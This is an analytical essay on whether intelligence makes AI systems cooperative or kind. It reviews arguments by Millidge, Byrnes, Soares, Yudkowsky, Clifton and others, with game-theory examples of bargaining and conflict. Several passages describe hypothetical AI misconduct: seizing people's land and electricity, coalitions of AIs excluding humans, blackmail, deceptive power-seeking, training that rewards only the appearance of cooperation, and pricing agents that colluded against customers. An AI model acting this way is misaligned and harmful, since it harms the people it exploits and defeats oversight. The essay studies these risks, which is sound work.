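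The comparison with reptiles is weak evidence. Mammals feed and protect their young, while most reptiles leave theirs to fend for themselves, so selection for parental care, rather than intelligence, could explain mammals' emotional warmth. Octopuses are clever but solitary, and sometimes cannibalistic. As further evidence for his view, Goertzel notes that training can influence how language models behave. That is encouraging for developers, but if training can shape a model's values, those values depend on the training and don't simply come with intelligence. His separate argument, about how developers will build AI, is stronger.

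In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel called reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a "stupid" goal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, replied that it is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals, and that an agent with this goal would be acting intelligently in pursuing it. Muehlhauser is right about what the word "intelligent" implies, but his reply doesn't show whether anyone is likely to build such an agent.

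In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) argues that even harsh competition favours cooperation, because a group whose members work together can beat individuals who fight alone. In his account, friendship evolved because friends help in times of trouble, and anger because it leads people to punish cheats. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as duty and honour. AI systems might cooperate better than people, since they could pass internal states directly to one another, remember every past dealing and read each other's code for signs of deceit.

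Millidge does not claim that this happens everywhere. He lists six conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain from working together.
- They have to guard against cheating and deception.
- They remember past dealings, so reputations matter.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best action afresh in every case.

The last condition is surprising because, in this respect, greater intelligence makes a lasting cooperative disposition *less* likely. "Don't steal" is a useful rule for someone who can't work out each time whether a theft would go unpunished. An agent that could work this out wouldn't need the rule. It might still cooperate nearly all the time, but only as long as its calculations favored cooperation.

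Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the talk that an agent doesn't need much intelligence to drop a rule. As a child he asked his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as the habit was no longer useful. Cooperation that an agent learned because it was useful could end just as quickly. Byrnes thinks friendship is robust only in an agent that values it for its own sake. Millidge answered that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that the cooperation it produces need not include humans. The point about humans is a large concession, because most people who ask whether AI will cooperate want to know whether it will cooperate with humans.

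### When one side is much stronger

The first premise, that cooperation is beneficial, depends on what the other side can offer or threaten. Suppose an AI gains 5 units a year by trading with a group of people, and would gain 20 if it took over the land and electricity they use. Taking over is better for the AI than trading unless the people can reduce that gain by more than 15 units. An intelligent AI with no concern for them would see this as clearly as it sees the benefits of trade.

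A strong party can gain by trading with a weaker one even if it is better at everything, but this result from economics assumes that neither side can simply take what the other has.

Millidge answers that an agent can be more powerful than any other agent without being more powerful than all of them together. For example, an agent with 30 units of power can defeat any one of ten agents with 5 units each, but not all ten at once. The weaker agents then have a reason to form a coalition, and the strong one has a reason to behave well. These incentives hold as long as the weaker agents can coordinate and the strong one can't bribe some of them.

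But the coalition might not include people. One commenter on the talk pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that the way people treat other animals is "not encouraging". Another thought that AI systems that coordinate well would look like a single agent to people outside the group. People could therefore be worse off if AI systems cooperate closely than if those systems compete.

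### Why capable agents can end up fighting

The second premise suggests that evenly matched intelligent agents would see that both would lose by fighting, and would settle, but *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) explains why they might not. It builds on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war when a peaceful division could leave both better off. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Fearon's two main answers were private information and promises that nobody can enforce.

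Imagine that two AI systems, Red and Blue, both want computing time worth 100 units. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 10 units. Red has a 30% chance of winning if Blue is strong and a 70% chance if Blue is weak. Blue knows whether it is strong or weak, but Red thinks the two are equally likely.

| | Red expects from fighting | Blue expects from fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
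| Blue is strong | 20 | 60 |
| Blue is weak | 60 | 20 |

Red makes one offer, which Blue accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. If Red offers 60, Blue accepts whether it is strong or weak, and Red keeps 40. If Red offers 20, a weak Blue accepts and Red keeps 80, but a strong Blue fights and Red expects 20. The low offer gives Red an average of 50, so Red makes it, and they fight half the time.

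When the two sides fight, Blue expects 60 and Red expects 20, so both could have done better by agreeing to a split of 70 for Blue and 30 for Red. Red's reasoning was sound, but it lost a sensible gamble. Being smarter would have helped only if it also let Red learn Blue's strength.

Blue can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak Blue would make the same announcement to get Red to raise its offer from 20 to 60. Only proof would help. If a strong Blue could prove its strength, it would, and Red would treat a Blue that offered no proof as weak. Neither kind of Blue would then need to fight.

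The second problem arises even when both sides know everything. Suppose Blue is weak today but will be strong next year, leaving aside whatever each side uses in the meantime. Red can expect 60 if it fights now. Blue offers Red 65 permanently and keeps 35, which leaves both better off than fighting now. But next year Blue could expect 60 from a fight, so it would no longer accept 35, and Red would get at most 40. Unless Blue can commit to keeping the deal, Red does better to attack today.

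This problem is especially relevant to AI because AI capabilities can grow quickly. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that both problems are especially likely between AI and people because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret what happens inside these systems, and the balance of power may shift suddenly. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom argue more generally that even a party that wants only security may attack a rival because it fears the rival is becoming too powerful.

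### Could AI systems solve these problems?

AI systems might be able to prove things about themselves that people can't. Blue could let Red inspect a copy of it, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Inspection is dangerous for Blue if it reveals a weakness that Red could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) therefore studies programs that reveal private information only if the other side commits to an agreement. Clifton and colleagues report that agents able to do this always have an efficient agreement available. The agents still have to reach that agreement, and in practice Blue would have to convince Red that the copy is genuine.

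Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why the solutions may not arrive in time. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals. Systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they become able to inspect one another. And some systems may be so complicated that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of them.

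A better ability to make commitments can even cause conflict. If Red and Blue are dividing 100 units, and each commits to fighting if it gets less than 60 without knowing what the other has done, they will fight because they can't both get 60. The drivers in the game of chicken crash for the same reason. Agents could reduce the danger by agreeing on a fallback for incompatible demands. But Clifton and colleagues warn that partly improving agents' ability to commit could lead to more threats and greater losses overall.

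An AI might also change what it wants to become a better partner. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI could have reason to rewrite its own goals so that others can partly observe them. In the example, if Blue made itself hate breaking agreements and could show this to Red, it would get its 35 units without a fight. This is the best route I know of from intelligence to a cooperative disposition, and it doesn't require evolution.

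However, the authors expect that the same drive would also improve an AGI's ability to threaten and blackmail, so the new goals would not necessarily be kind.

### Feeling with others and calculating what they will do

Even if intelligent agents often cooperate, they may do it without kindness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds* distinguishes empathy from sympathy, which usually go together in people. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting others by imagining oneself in their place. For example, a manager can predict how an employee will react to a pay cut by imagining receiving one and noticing the anger. Sympathy is being hurt by another person's pain or pleased by their happiness.

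Yudkowsky thinks people rely on empathy because a brain is too complicated for them to model from scratch, and they already have a similar one to consult. Once this ability existed, evolution needed only a small further change to make people care about each other's feelings. He suggests that this caring may have begun with a mother's love for her children and later spread to allies who returned favours.

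An AI could calculate how the employee would react, for example from records of how thousands of people reacted to pay cuts. It would not need to feel anything like anger itself. This would be theory of mind in the full sense, but it would give the AI no reason to care about the employee. Psychopathy suggests that even humans can predict other people's reactions without being concerned for them.

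Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, extends the case. Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, gives four reasons to think that human kindness depended on particular features of human evolution:

- Kindness helped our ancestors to form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others can read, could do the same work.
- Human kindness has many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger. Another mind would probably fill them in differently.
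- People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagined pain hurts. An AI may have no such overlap.
- An AI that reflects on its own goals may discard kindness. If it were kind only to people in front of its camera, it could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or to no one.

The first reason is the strongest. Language models have already used contracts and mediators to cooperate while mostly citing their own payoffs. The second reason is not enough to support Soares's conclusion, because kindness that differed from ours in its details might still be good enough to live with. The fourth is speculative. One reply to the essay is that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid changes it expects to remove that value. The risk of losing the value is greatest while it is still only partly formed.

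### Would empathy arise anyway?

Soares also gives evidence on the other side. If exploiting people were always the better strategy, selection would have turned everyone into sociopaths, and it hasn't. People are fairly good at noticing who actually cares about them, and prefer to deal with those who do. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a related argument, that an AI will also live among intelligent creatures who treat it according to whether they can understand and trust it. This argument is reasonable for systems that others can check and refuse to deal with, but it is weaker if an AI can prove its reliability in some other way or no longer needs anyone's trust.

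Millidge had earlier proposed, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), that empathy does not have to be selected for specifically. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to learn to predict how rewarding a new one will be. A child who likes hugs may represent "I am getting a hug" and "she is getting a hug" in similar ways. The child's brain then predicts reward for the second as well as the first, so the child is pleased to see someone else hugged.

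Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, objects that the spillover wouldn't last. Someone who likes feta may expect to like tofu because the two look alike, but one bite corrects the mistake. In the same way, a child soon learns that they don't feel a hug someone else receives. For concern to persist, something must stop the brain from making this correction, and Byrnes thinks that mechanism had to evolve. He accepts that people simulate others' feelings by default, but denies that this makes them care.

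Byrnes makes the stronger argument in this exchange, though a commenter raised one qualification. If a child eats well when the rest of the family is content, other people's happiness does predict reward, and that association needs no correction. An AI might likewise learn to value people's wellbeing if its own rewards kept depending on it, but it might stop valuing it once they no longer did.

Several critics of Soares argue that developers could build kindness deliberately, by working out how human social instincts operate and creating something similar, without repeating the evolution that produced them. Most of these critics still agree with Soares that kindness shouldn't be expected to come with intelligence or with ordinary training.

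### What language models learn from human text

The most important reply is that developers now build AI differently from Yudkowsky's example, which was an AI with an arbitrary goal. A language model starts by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people comforting, thanking and forgiving one another. Millidge argues that cultures put their cooperative values into words so that each generation can learn them, and that language models have learned them too. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are much easier to make generally nice than an AI that learns the way a brain does.

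This considerably weakens the claim that AI values will be alien. It doesn't show that they will be good, because human writing is also full of fraud, revenge and cruelty, which a model must learn to predict too. Developers train their models on broadly similar text, yet the models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Training on this text seems to enable a model to take on a cooperative character, while later training and the situation affect whether it does. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) leaves open whether AI agents can come to value cooperation for its own sake and not only as a strategy.

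### Evolution and training compared

Both evolution and training keep what scores well, but they differ in ways that matter for cooperation.

| | Human evolution | Typical training of a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Genes in a population, over generations | The numbers inside one network, in many small steps |
| Other agents | The same companions, often for years | Mostly separate tasks, with no partner who remembers |
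| Shared interests | Relatives share some of their genes | Copies share every number, but not always a score |
| What raises the score | Surviving offspring | Predicting text, solving problems, pleasing raters |

Evolution can only build in drives, such as affection, that tended to lead to more offspring, and leave an animal to learn what to do in each situation. Training adjusts behaviour directly, and developers can reward helpfulness in millions of examples. For this reason, some of Soares's critics think the right comparison for training is what a person learns in one lifetime. But if the score measures only whether behaviour looks cooperative, training can reward an agent that merely appears to cooperate.

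By Hamilton's rule, an animal should help an identical twin whenever the twin gains more than the helper loses. Whether this carries over to copies of an AI depends on how the developer assigns credit. Suppose one copy loses 1 point by helping another copy gain 3. If training credits each action only with the acting copy's own points, helping scores −1 and becomes less likely, even though the copies are identical. If training credits both copies' points, helping scores +2 and becomes more likely. If the developer instead tests whole networks against copies of themselves and keeps the best, a network that always helps beats one that never helps, averaging 2 points a round instead of 0.

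The next table sets common kinds of training against three conditions that help cooperation to evolve.

| Training setup | Can a partner respond? | Do partners meet again? | Does helping raise the helper's score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting human text | No | No | Only by matching helpful text |
| Solving mathematics problems alone | No | No | No |
| Pleasing human raters | Yes, through the rating | Rarely | Yes, if the rater notices |
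| Games with separate scores | Yes | If the designer allows it | If partners return the help |
| Games with a shared score | Yes | If the designer allows it | Yes |

Solving problems alone meets none of the three conditions, yet much recent reasoning training takes this form. It can make a model far better at mathematics without giving it any reason to help anyone, though it doesn't reward harming anyone either. *The Selfish Machine* makes a similar point in the optimists' favour. It traces selfishness and aggression to natural selection and asks whether an AI that arose differently would have them. A system trained only on isolated problems might be indifferent to others, which is safer than hostility as long as those others aren't in its way.

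If a developer trains agents together and keeps those that do best *relative* to their opponents, an action that lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its opponent's by 3 widens the agent's lead by 2. Clifton and colleagues warn that such training could select for spite, which makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains.

Selection also continues after training, when companies copy the systems that sell and drop the rest. *AI and Evolution*, which presents Dan Hendrycks's argument, says the most successful AIs will be those that can deceive people and seek power. That follows only if customers and regulators can't detect the deceit or don't punish it. If they detect and punish it, the same competition favours honest systems.

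### Systems trained in isolation

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of building AI leaves out what cooperation requires. Joel Leibo, who led the experiments with apples and wolves, is a co-author. They call the usual approach solipsistic because it treats the world as if it doesn't react. A model learns from fixed text, trains against a fixed scoring program and takes fixed tests. Once in use, however, it meets people, companies and other AIs that change their behaviour in response to it.

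In one example, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their users a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the phantom bookings as real demand. Although each system does its own task well, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat out.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly intelligent system might fail to predict these reactions, because a new system creates situations for which no past data exist, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. They add that a free society wouldn't accept an AI that imposed outcomes on people, even if its predictions were right, because people expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

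These are good reasons to doubt that prediction alone would be enough, but weaker reasons to think that a system trained in isolation couldn't *learn* to cooperate. People handle unprecedented situations by talking, trying things out and adjusting, and a capable system could do the same if its developers let it. The paper also defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. No single system can be cooperative on its own under that definition, however it was trained, so part of the conclusion follows from the definition.

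Trivedi and colleagues argue more convincingly against the idea that competition will produce cooperation without anyone designing for it. They point out that evolved cooperation needs repeated dealings with recognisable partners, some form of reputation or punishment, and enough time for selection to work before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can easily shed a system's bad reputation by retraining it or running it under another name.

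Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems among partners that adapt, and designing the institutions the systems will operate in. Adaptive partners would supply conditions that isolated training lacks, but they don't guarantee that outsiders benefit. They cite language-model pricing agents that came to charge more than the competitive price without being told to. The sellers gained by competing less on price, at their customers' expense.
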